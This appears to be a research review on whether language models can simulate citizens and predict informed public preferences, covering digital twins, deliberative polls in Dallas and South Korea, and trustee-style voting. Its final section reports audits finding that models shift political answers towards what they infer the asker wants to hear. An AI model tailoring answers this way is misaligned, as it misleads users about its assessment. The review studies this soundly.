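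It is harder to predict who holds which opinion. A twin can score well on accuracy by predicting that its human counterpart dislikes crime, as nearly everyone does, even if it can't predict which of two people wants longer sentences. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore measured the correlation across people between the twins' answers and their human counterparts' answers to each question. It was modest, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. In the European study, the correlation was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5 mini. A statistical estimate of the typical answer for each profile reached 0.44, so the models' low correlations were partly due to poor use of the information they had.

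### Choosing between life stories

A model can predict a person's choices fairly well without knowing anything about that person. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans which of two invented life stories they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and much else. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, and GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs of stories.

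GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The correlation was 0.33 when the model answered directly, 0.36 when it reasoned first, and 0.22 between two people. This means the model's choice matched a person's about two thirds of the time, compared with 61% for another person's choice.

This does not mean that the model predicts people's choices better than their own earlier answers do. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. The other respondent's answer is a poor guide partly because that person has their own tastes and sometimes answers carelessly. On average, 71% of answers go to the more popular story in a pair, so always guessing that story would be more accurate than relying on a randomly chosen person's answer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's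 true preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, with a margin of error of more than 20 points.

Information about the person hardly improved the model's predictions, even when it included their age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight attitude questions. The model's accuracy comes from having learned what Americans typically want.

The model does not seem to have memorised the results, because the researchers collected its choices before publishing any. Its answers also reflected how strongly people care. The researchers calculated how much income people would give up for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work, and GPT-5.4's direct answers implied values within 50% of the human ones. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices slightly better, but its implied values were off by 50% to 150%. This is good evidence that a model can estimate average preferences on a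 subject without published polls, though choosing a life is quite different from choosing a policy that divides political parties.

### Predicting Brazilians' policy choices

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether models could help citizens express views on many policies instead of just choosing a candidate. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to compare pairs of proposals and choose the one they preferred. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The volunteers made 8,719 choices, about 33 each.

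The researchers fine-tuned each model on the choices and demographic details of half the participants, then had it predict the choices of the other half. LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were more accurate for left-wing and college-educated participants, even after the researchers balanced the numbers in each group.

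*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) gives a fuller version with six models and a tougher baseline, the "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose between a proposal from Lula's programme and one from outside it, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 combinations of model, voter group and programme. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the bundle rule makes no prediction.

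The models had therefore learned something beyond the division between left and right, but not necessarily anything about individuals. Some proposals, such as clean energy, may be popular with everyone. A model could learn this from the training half and outperform the bundle rule without being able to distinguish one left-wing voter from another.

For collective preferences, the researchers calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won:

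$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people chose proposal $i$ over proposal $j$. They then used $R^2$ to measure how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates among all 267 participants. $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the two sets of rates, and 100% is a perfect linear match.

A 5% sample contained only about 13 people, so each proposal appeared in only about 13 comparisons, and $R^2$ was about 30%. The researchers fine-tuned a model on that sample, had it predict the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants, and added these predictions to the real answers, which raised $R^2$ to about 75%. When the sample included a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised $R^2$ by 7 to 10 points. In the 2024 version of the study, adding predictions no longer helped once the sample included 30% to 40% of participants.

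This is a large improvement for very small samples, but it is mostly in estimating which proposals are more popular, rather than exactly how much support each has. The participants were left-leaning volunteers, so the results are weak evidence about Brazil as a whole. Some models were also unreliable, making the same choice less than 70% of the time when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

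A similar method might make a small deliberative poll more informative. A researcher could fine-tune a model on the answers of a few dozen people who had spent a weekend learning about the issues, then use it to predict what similar people would say after learning about the issues too. The Brazilian volunteers received no briefing, so we can't tell from their results whether this would work.

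## Simulated citizens tested against real deliberative polls

Researchers can use deliberative polls to check whether a language model can predict how learning more would change people's minds. Two research teams have compared simulated citizens with participants in real polls, one in the United States and one in South Korea. In both comparisons, the simulated citizens did not change their answers the way the real participants had.

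### The case for simulating minipublics

A minipublic is a small body of citizens, usually chosen by lot, that learns about an issue and gives a judgement. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are both examples, and both are slow and expensive to organise. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil propose having a language model write hypothetical deliberations to support human judgement rather than replace it. They imagine a health official in New Zealand who hears of a dangerous new virus. Within minutes, a model could write a debate about quarantine and travel rules, and the official could send a summary to affected communities for comment. Trainee facilitators could also practise on simulated groups, and towns that cannot afford a citizens' assembly might get some of its benefits from a simulation.

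*Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, by Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, proposes using simulations to design better minipublics. Organisers could test different ways of recruiting people or running the discussion before spending money on a real event. The paper suggests first checking such a simulation against a past event with a known result.

Other researchers simulate particular people. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used data from small groups of Britons looking for common ground on questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, read a consensus statement drafted by a model, and criticised it. The researchers fine-tuned language models to write these contributions on a person's behalf. They consider a stand-in good if the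 group ends up with an equally good outcome, even if the stand-in's words differ from the person's. They report that training such stand-ins is feasible. But the participants received no briefing, so the study provides little evidence about whether a stand-in would learn from one as the person would.

These uses need different amounts of realism. A trainee can learn something from a simulated group that behaves a little oddly, but an official who wants to know what the public would think after a briefing needs simulated citizens whose opinions match the public's at the start and change as much as the public's would.

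### Reading the Dallas briefing

Wali and Tayyab tested this with their profiles of the 526 voters who took part in America in One Room. They compared the change in each model's answers after it read the briefing with the change in the real participants' answers over the weekend. They focused on five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. For example, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that those people "just don't know enough".

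| | Average change | Profiles used |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 526 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 526 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 100 |

A positive number is supposed to mean more hostility. On this measure, real people became slightly less hostile, but GPT-5.1's simulated citizens became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. Three other models' simulated citizens became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as real people did, and DeepSeek's hardly changed.

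The averages exaggerate how far those three models overshot, because one of the five statements is friendly. It says that the other side has good reasons, though there are better ones against. Real participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which the average counts as a rise in hostility. Reversing the scoring of that statement gives an average change of −0.62 for people, +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and −1.31 for Gemini. GPT-5.1 still moves in the opposite direction from people, but Gemini's change is only about twice the human change.

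The starting points matter too. On "They just don't know enough", the average for GPT-5.1's simulated citizens rose from 4.75 to 6.03 after the briefing, almost exactly matching real people, who stayed at about 6 throughout. This close match was the exception. On whether the other side believes untrue things, people's average fell from 7.67 to 7.37, while GPT-5.1's rose from 4.47 to 4.93.

To find out whether the policy arguments caused these changes, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on non-political subjects such as chess, gardening and the history of pasta. GPT-5.1 and Gemini both then showed a 0.75-point fall in hostility. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's increase in hostility. The test also shows that over half of Gemini's apparent response to the briefing might have appeared after any long text.

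They then named the party in each statement, so a simulated Republican, for example, rated either Democrats or Republicans. The test excluded independents, which left 326 profiles.

| | Change towards the other party | Change towards own party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.24 | −1.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.34 | +0.42 |

After the same briefing, GPT-5.1's simulated partisans became more hostile to the other party and much less hostile to their own. Gemini's did the opposite. Wali and Tayyab call this "self-sycophancy", meaning that the model follows its own stereotype of such a person rather than estimating how the briefing would affect them. They say GPT-5.1 stereotypes partisans as hating their opponents, while Gemini stereotypes them as favouring their own side.

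That may be right, though favouritism does not easily explain why Gemini's simulated partisans became more critical of their own party. There are also no human answers to the own-party statements, so it is hard to say how much change would be realistic. The clearest lesson is that wording matters. Naming the party shrank Gemini's change from −1.36 to −0.34, although dropping the independents may account for some of this. The original wording left it unclear who "those people" were when a model played an independent.

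Common remedies helped only in part. Showing GPT-5.1's simulated citizens comments from other simulated participants reduced the increase in hostility from 0.50 to 0.17 points, but the same change nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot. Asking Gemini to reason step by step, or putting the profile before the briefing, stopped it from moving in the wrong direction on any of the five statements, but its average change remained more than five times the human one. Removing the party label reduced the overshoot to about four times. (These multiples all use the human figure of −0.21, so they are too high for the reason given above.)

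For estimating informed preferences, the 47 policy questions matter more than the five about the other party. GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on 12 of the 47, which is much better than chance, but a researcher would not know in advance which 12. Only 6% to 16% of the models' policy answers moved by at least two points on the 0-to-10 scale, compared with almost half of people's. Some of the human movement probably comes from careless answers, but models that so rarely make changes this large will probably miss many real changes of opinion.

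The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models only read the briefing, while Fishkin and colleagues attribute the warmer feelings in Dallas to contact between the two parties' supporters. If people who only read the briefing would not have warmed to the other side, DeepSeek's lack of change may be realistic. A rise in hostility seems less realistic. Wali and Tayyab cite a study by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, which found that factual corrections almost never backfired across 52 issues, although it was about beliefs rather than dislike of opponents.

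The models also had to answer with only a number, and reasoning was turned off where the provider allowed it. The runs date from December 2025 and January 2026, so newer models might do better.

### Korean opinions before any debate

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They first tested whether their simulated citizens held realistic opinions by giving 640 invented Koreans, each with a short life story, eight policy questions from two national surveys. Each question offered two positions.

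The simulated share choosing the first position differed from the survey share by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. For example, 98% of the Koreans simulated by GPT-6-sol preferred looser income limits on housing loans over more reserved homes for young families, compared with 53% in the survey. On family support, 11% of them preferred tax breaks for parents over cash, compared with 56% in the survey.

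The models were also bad at predicting which groups would be more favourable. When the survey showed a difference between two groups, such as the young and the old, GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with the rest tied. Simulated people within a group were also too alike. On the environmental questions in their original format, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same two options almost half the time, while real pairs did so 4% to 8% of the time.

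These errors are several times larger than those of the best models in the American study by Shor and colleagues. The profiles contained no party or ideology, the information that helps most on political questions. The life stories did not make up for this, since the average error was 31 points with them and 30 with demographics alone. Language is probably not the main reason for the larger errors, because GPT-6-sol was off by 33 points in a smaller version with invented Americans.

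### Debating others and talking alone

Jang and colleagues then put the simulated Koreans into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every member read the whole discussion so far and added two to four sentences. After each round, the model privately answered the original question again for each member.

Two other language models rated the debates as respectful and well argued, and found that members responded to one another more as the rounds went on. Between 35% and 50% of members changed sides. On six of the seven questions where groups could be evenly divided, the three-to-three split became a clear majority.

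The researchers ran the same groups again as a "sealed monologue". Each member still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier contributions. If the members' arguments to one another caused the changes, far fewer members should now have changed sides. In fact, the groups ended up in almost the same place. These are GPT-6-sol's results for some of the questions:

| Question | Members choosing the first position at the end, of six: debate | Monologue |
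|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth, or the reverse | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Looser loan limits or reserved homes | 5.70 | 5.55 |
| Renewable energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Environmental penalties or voluntary effort | 2.50 | 1.95 |

For five of the six models, debate and monologue differed by less than half a member on average. Other members did have some influence, since a group's results differed slightly more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. This was especially true on environmental penalties, the only question on which the Koreans simulated by GPT-6-sol were fairly evenly divided at the start.

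A similar result for real people would not be very surprising, since opinions on the New Haven airport probably changed mostly before the formal discussion. But those residents had read a briefing, while the simulated Koreans had received no information, and around four in ten of them changed sides after reading only a few sentences they had written themselves. All the members of a group also came from the same model, so the arguments they gave each other were probably much like those each would have produced alone.

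The groups seemed to move towards an answer that the model was biased towards. On six of the seven questions, groups finished with similar views whether they began unanimous for one position, unanimous for the other, or evenly split. Some groups ended with a majority for a position that none of their members had held at the start.

Adding one line to the first round's prompt, reminding each member of the side it had chosen in the survey, cut the share changing sides from between 40% and 49% to between 0% and 15%, depending on the model. A researcher can therefore make the simulated public easy to persuade or almost immovable without changing any of the arguments. This effect doesn't show in the transcripts, since groups in which nobody changed sides scored about as well for quality as groups in which nearly half did.

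### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were more than a quarter built. Supporters cited the 1.6 trillion won already spent and the need for a steady power supply, while opponents cited the risk of an accident with 3.8 million people living within 30 km of the site.

Jang and colleagues used surveys of the 471 panel members taken before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Among those who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0%, then 59.3%, then 59.2%, and the panel recommended resuming.

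These figures leave out the biggest change, which was the fall in the undecided share of the panel from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. The split between the sides among those with an opinion barely moved.

The researchers ran the simulation with the records of 498 respondents to the first survey, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each model received a person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. It answered for that person, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and took part in a three-round debate in a group of six. The table shows the percentage who favored resuming, among those who took a side.

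| | At the start | After the information | After the debate | After the monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

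Every model ended with a majority for halting, though GPT-4.1-mini's was very narrow. Predicting no change from the first survey's split would have been off by about two points, while the models were off by 10 to 29 points.

Averaging the models' estimates would have helped before the debate but not after it. Before the information was provided, their average was 55%, close to the panel's 57%, because some estimates were too high and others too low. After the debate, the average was 41%, 18 points below the panel's figure, because all six estimates were too low and their errors no longer cancelled out.

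When the profiles included party, the models nearly always identified which of two groups was more supportive if the real difference exceeded five points, but their estimates for each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average. When "I reserve judgment" was an option, indecision fell in every model, as it had in the panel.

Telling each agent the real person's first answer brought the final figures closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%, but mostly because the agents repeated what they had been told. Among agents whose own answer after the summaries had differed from the real person's first answer, at least 88% in every model ended up on the side named in the prompt. Adding real opinions improves the forecast by suppressing change, so it works well when the balance of opinion hardly moves but would work badly for a poll where it moved a lot.

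In a separate test, the researchers showed each agent an argument against its position and varied only the source it was attributed to. With GPT-6-sol, 75% of agents switched sides when the argument had no source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. When it was attributed to the agent itself, as something it had said earlier, 93% switched. Real people may also trust experts more than strangers, but few would change their opinion because someone falsely told them they had already argued the opposite.

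### Whether the models remembered the result

The poll is well known, and all six models correctly named the option the panel had recommended when asked directly. Memory of the result could have made the simulation look more accurate than it was, or distorted it in some other way. Jang and colleagues therefore reran everything with a fictional plant called Garam, removing the date and disguising several place names. In the rerun, no model's final figure moved more than two points closer to the panel's, and three moved further away. Claude Haiku's fell from 37% to 20%.

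Knowledge of the outcome therefore does not explain why the models missed it, and may have helped them. When the plant had a fictional name, starting support for resuming construction was lower in five of the six models, and the average fell from 55% to 42%. If the real name had been prompting models to recall that the public backed construction, a simulation of a new issue would lack that help. A model might also have recognised the case despite the fictional name, because the summaries still mentioned a real earthquake and kept the real costs.

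Several features of the test limit what can be concluded from the failure. Five facts about a person are very little information. The two summaries were each about 340 Korean characters long, roughly a paragraph, while the panel had weeks of material and three days with experts and moderators. Most of the models' average fall in support came right after they read the summaries. Perhaps the summaries made the better case for halting, and real people who read nothing else would have moved the same way, but nobody has tested this. All six models ran with reasoning switched off, and the test covered a single poll in which the balance of opinion hardly changed.

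### Change without information

The two studies used different models in different countries, but in both, simulated citizens changed their answers a good deal when they had learned nothing relevant. In Wali and Tayyab's study they did so after being given articles about pasta and chess, and in Jang and colleagues' study they did so after talking to themselves. The control group in Dallas, which received no briefing, hardly changed its answers.

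A researcher therefore can't attribute the difference between a simulated citizen's answers before and after a briefing to the information alone, because some of that difference comes from having more text in the prompt. Running the simulation again with an irrelevant briefing and subtracting the change it produces would remove part of the problem. It would not have fixed the results from GPT-5.1, whose simulated citizens became 1.25 points more hostile after the political briefing than after the irrelevant one.

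The studies are weaker evidence about whether models could predict the effect of a single clear fact. Neither tested a correction like KFF's about the size of the aid budget, which is obviously relevant to people's opinions on aid. Predicting how people would respond to such a correction is probably easier than predicting how a weekend of discussion would change their views on immigration or nuclear power.

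### Stronger models and richer profiles

Stronger models with reasoning switched on do not seem to solve the problem by themselves. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,320 discussions among groups of five agents on topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies, and 660 comparison runs in which the agents answered the same questions twice without discussion. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, some of them with reasoning. The discussions scored about as well as human ones on an automated measure of respect and justification.

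To measure whether deliberation had improved the group's thinking, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Participants rate a list of reasons and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, $\rho_C$ is the correlation between their ratings of the reasons, and $\rho_P$ is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Then

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \big(\text{average of } |\rho_C - \rho_P| \text{ over all pairs}\big)$$

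The index is high when the people who agree about the reasons are also the ones who agree about the policies. It rose by an average of 0.099 in the real assemblies and 0.029 among the agents, even though the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The agents' index rose most on a practical question about a bridge, and fell on Swiss health care and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The index does not measure which policy gained support, so these results are only indirect evidence about informed preferences.

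The agents' opinions also began only about a third as far apart as people's. In a pilot of 60 debates, Flechtner gave each agent a profile based on one of five clusters of real survey answers. This spread the agents' opinions further apart than those of real participants, but the index still did not improve. In the real assemblies, people came to agree more about policies than about reasons, whereas the agents came to agree more about reasons and no more about policies. Richer profiles can therefore widen the range of opinions at the start without making the later changes realistic.

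### Training on real discussions

The most encouraging results come from models that learned from records of people changing their minds. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected discussions among 2,788 Americans in groups of four. Each person privately rated their agreement with a statement, exchanged posts and short chats with each of the other three in turn, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers gave language models each person's demographic details, first opinion and reasons, and had the models simulate the discussion and the second rating.

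Without fine-tuning, the simulated groups agreed too quickly. The spread (standard deviation) of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 in simulations with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. After the model was fine-tuned on other groups' discussions, the simulated spread fell by 0.06. Fine-tuning also brought two other small models closer to people, including on topics outside the training data. *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024) had already found that agents gave way more easily than people, with about six times the odds of changing their opinion in a conversation.

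This seems to conflict with Flechtner's finding that agents drifted slightly apart. The results probably differ because his agents mostly started with similar opinions and had little room to converge, while Chuang and colleagues started theirs from the varied opinions of real people.

After fine-tuning, the model was still noticeably wrong about how individuals' private opinions moved. The participants also had no briefing or experts, and talked for less than half an hour. But the study shows that training can reduce language models' tendency to agree too much, even on new subjects.

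In another approach, the language model doesn't decide how far opinions move. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 try to persuade people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked for their opinion after each message. About half of the people barely changed their opinion. The others shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

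One type of simulated person has a small network of linked beliefs, each with a probability. A language model splits each message into arguments and matches each one to the relevant beliefs. A formula then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply consistent with the new ones. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored how human the conversations and changes of opinion looked, from 0 to 100. The simulated person with the belief network scored 81, real people 80, and an ordinary simulated person 65.

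The design is promising because it makes each change of opinion explicit, so a researcher can inspect it and correct the formula. The score is weaker evidence, since a model's rating of what looks human may be wrong in the same ways as a simulation. The conversations were also attempts at persuasion by one side, and simulating them is a different task from predicting how someone would weigh a balanced briefing.

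### Finding arguments and checking facts

Discussion can improve models' answers when the question has a right answer. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that discussion before answering improved the joint judgement of small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on tasks that included forecasting and estimating a physical quantity. The models came from different families, so each could contribute something the others lacked. Such discussion might help check the facts in a briefing, but it can't show which policy a particular Korean would prefer after reading the briefing.

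Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments rather than to predict opinions. Their GPT-6-sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first contribution and 4.1 over the whole debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers had no record of the reasons real Koreans would give, so they could not check whether the models had missed any important ones.

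A small trial supports this use. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) built a tool that listened to a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and offered comments from the point of view of people who were absent. Participants and facilitators said it raised perspectives they had not considered, but they also said some of its comments were too general and worried about relying on it too much. The students could ignore poor suggestions and still formed their own final opinions.

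## How the modeller's values enter the estimate

Every estimate of an informed preference depends on choices that the evidence does not settle. The modeller is whoever makes these choices, whether a researcher, a campaign or the company that developed the language model. Two careful modellers can therefore study the same public and reach opposite conclusions about what most informed citizens would prefer.

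### Six choices in one estimate

Suppose a city is considering a charge of $1 a trip on drivers, and wants to know how many residents would support it if they were informed. (The figures for this city are invented.)

The modeller has to decide which facts matter. Say that 45% of residents now support a congestion charge. If they learned that it would shorten the average journey by five minutes, support might rise to 55%. If they also learned that each car commuter would pay about $500 a year, it might fall to 48%. Both facts are true and relevant, but the estimate shows majority support only if the modeller leaves out the cost to commuters.

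Someone also has to write the briefing, and the choice of writer may affect the result. The transport department would probably open with the five minutes and a drivers' association with the $500, and readers may give more weight to whichever comes first. Language models can be much more sensitive to wording than that. In the study by Fulay and colleagues, GPT-4o mini acted as trustee for 100 invented Americans. It voted Yes 97% of the time on a proposal to raise tariffs and 100% of the time on a proposal to keep them low.

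The modeller then decides which of each resident's traits to hold fixed. Well-informed residents may own fewer cars, partly because some of them sold theirs after learning what driving costs. Estimated informed support might be 49% if the modeller holds car ownership fixed and 53% if the modeller leaves it out. Ahlstrom-Vij's estimate for the EU referendum varied from 2.5 to 6.3 points for a similar reason.

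Drivers would start paying at once, while the better buses that the charge pays for would arrive years later, so it matters how far ahead the modeller looks. The version of Fulay and colleagues' trustee prediction that covers six five-year periods uses this formula:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \delta^{t} u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the benefit score for period $t$, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much each period counts relative to the one before. The option with the higher $U$ again gets the vote. Suppose a driver's scores for Yes are 40 in the first period and 55 in each later one, and the scores for No are 50 throughout. The vote is Yes if $\delta$ is above about 0.71, which corresponds to a discount rate below about 7% a year. The estimated vote therefore changes from Yes to No if the modeller uses a rate of 10% instead of 3%. Economists defend a wide range of rates.

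The modeller also has to choose how to combine the individual answers into one result. Suppose two thirds of residents each have a 55% chance of supporting the charge once informed, and the others have a 10% chance. Averaging the chances gives 40% support, while counting each resident's most likely vote gives 67%. That choice is mostly technical, but deciding whose benefit counts for more is a value judgement. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) used a conventional traffic model to compare 27 ways of funding Chicago's public transport. The package with the greatest total benefit charges drivers 50 cents a trip, while the one that does most for the worst-off traveller charges them $1 and is otherwise identical.

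If the modeller uses simulated citizens, the last choice is which language model to use.

### Simulated transport referendums

Yan and colleagues put the 27 packages to a simulated vote. Each package combined a fare, a sales tax and a driver fee, each set at one of three levels. A language model represented each of Chicago's 77 community areas and voted for whatever best served that area. It received the travel times and costs that the traffic model predicted for every package, along with instructions to consider residents' incomes, their spending money and how easily they could get around. The votes are trustee predictions made with fairly detailed information.

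With GPT-4o, the same package won whether the agents ranked five packages, approved exactly five or approved as many as they liked. Changing the language model did change the winner. The table shows the winners of ten ranked-choice votes. The exercise puts Chicago's actual sales tax for transport at 1% and its driver fee at zero.

| | Without local figures | With local figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% tax, 50-cent fee (10 votes) | 1% tax, 50-cent fee (8); 1% tax, $1 fee (2) |
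| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% tax, 50-cent fee (6); 1% tax, 50-cent fee (4) | 0.5% tax, 50-cent fee (8); the same with a higher fare (2) |

The local figures described each area's incomes, household spending and reliance on public transport. Giving the agents this information made the two models disagree more. GPT-4o then kept the tax at 1% in every vote, while Claude halved it in every vote. A consultant could tell the city that informed residents want to keep the tax, or that they want to halve it, and support either claim with a properly run simulation.

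Yan and colleagues note that the two models' average preferences were broadly similar, and that the agents for poorer areas tended to oppose higher taxes, as one would expect, which suggests that the votes were not arbitrary. But a referendum has one winner, and there was no real vote to show which model was closer to Chicagoans' views.

### Trustee predictions and default stances

A model's default stance is the position it takes on an issue when it has no profile to imitate. Fulay and colleagues tested whether a model's trustee predictions follow its default stance. They chose ten contested topics, such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree: vaccinating schoolchildren, the safety of genetically modified food, fluoride in water, free trade and limits on carbon emissions. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku whether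 each policy would benefit society, and treated the answers as the default stances. The default stances on the contested topics were mostly liberal.

Each model then voted on behalf of the 100 invented Americans, using five prompts as a delegate and six as a trustee. The table shows how often the votes on contested policies matched the model's default stance. The trustee figures are those with the most weight on the long term.

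| | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees.

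Republican profiles moved by far the most, and they account for slightly more than the whole net shift because Democratic profiles moved a little the other way. The difference between the parties shrank from 73 points to 24, so the trustees in effect judged that Republicans and Democrats have much the same interests on issues they have argued about for decades.

Some of the shift may come from poor delegate predictions, since real Republicans might agree with these liberal defaults more than 19% of the time. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys are especially error-prone for Republicans and for Black adults. If the delegates portrayed Republicans as more conservative than they are, the shift would look larger than it really is.

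Part of the shift also comes from a tendency to favour whatever the question proposes. Each policy had two opposite wordings, so a model's default could be Yes to one and No to the other. With GPT-4o mini as trustee, agreement with the default rose on all 11 contested statements where the default was Yes, and fell on nearly all where it was No. GPT-4o mini also voted almost unanimously both to allow genetically modified food and to ban it. This tendency is not a political leaning, but it makes GPT-4o mini a poor trustee for anyone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet mostly moved towards their defaults in both wordings, so the tendency cannot explain most of their shift.

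The larger model from each company moved further than the smaller one. All four models are now old, and newer ones might behave differently, but this result gives no reason to expect that greater ability alone will solve the problem.

### Information or bias

On the five topics where experts agree, the trustees mostly moved towards the experts. Republican profiles went from 68% to 87% agreement, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustee predictions can improve decisions where experts agree, but add bias where they don't.

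That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it. The default stances matched the experts on all five topics, apart from one answer, so a model that ignored the voter and drifted towards its default would also have moved towards the experts. The exception does little to rule this out. Claude Sonnet rejected the statement that genetically modified food should be allowed "because they are safe to consume", but it also rejected a ban, so it probably objected to the wording.

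Economists call this an identification problem, which means that the data fit several explanations equally well. One can write the shift from delegate to trustee as

$$\text{shift} = I + W + B$$

where $I$ is the effect of correcting the voter's mistakes, $W$ is the effect of counting the voter's welfare in place of their values, and $B$ is the pull of the default stance. For Republicans on contested policies the total is 43 points. It could be 40 points of information and 3 of bias, or the reverse. Adding another 10,000 invented voters would measure the 43 more precisely without revealing how to divide it.

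$W$ is easy to overlook. Several of the policies, such as a universal pension and free housing for the homeless, would give money or services to people who have little. Low-income profiles may have moved towards Yes partly because they would be better off. But an informed preference does not change a person's values, so an estimate of one should include $I$ and exclude $W$ and $B$.

To separate information from bias, a researcher needs cases where they point in opposite directions. One test would use topics on which experts agree and the model's default is wrong. If the trustee still moved towards the experts, it would be using information. Another would give the same briefing to two models with opposite defaults. Their predictions should converge if they depend on the facts rather than on the defaults. In the Chicago votes, which come close to this second test, GPT-4o and Claude did not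 converge, but they may differ for reasons unrelated to politics. It would be better still to compare the predictions with the answers of real people who had learned the facts.

### What models lean towards

Audits of AI models frequently find a left-liberal leaning, but a modeller may not be able to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the measured leaning varies with the topic, the model and the wording of the prompt.

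The political lean of a model's answers also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the American public. On the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. When each question opened with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

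The models may be tailoring their answers to what they infer the asker wants to hear, and a bare list of survey questions may lead them to infer that the asker is an academic. When asked to describe the person behind such questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. On 30 very partisan questions, they answered 75% of the time that this person wanted the Democratic answer.

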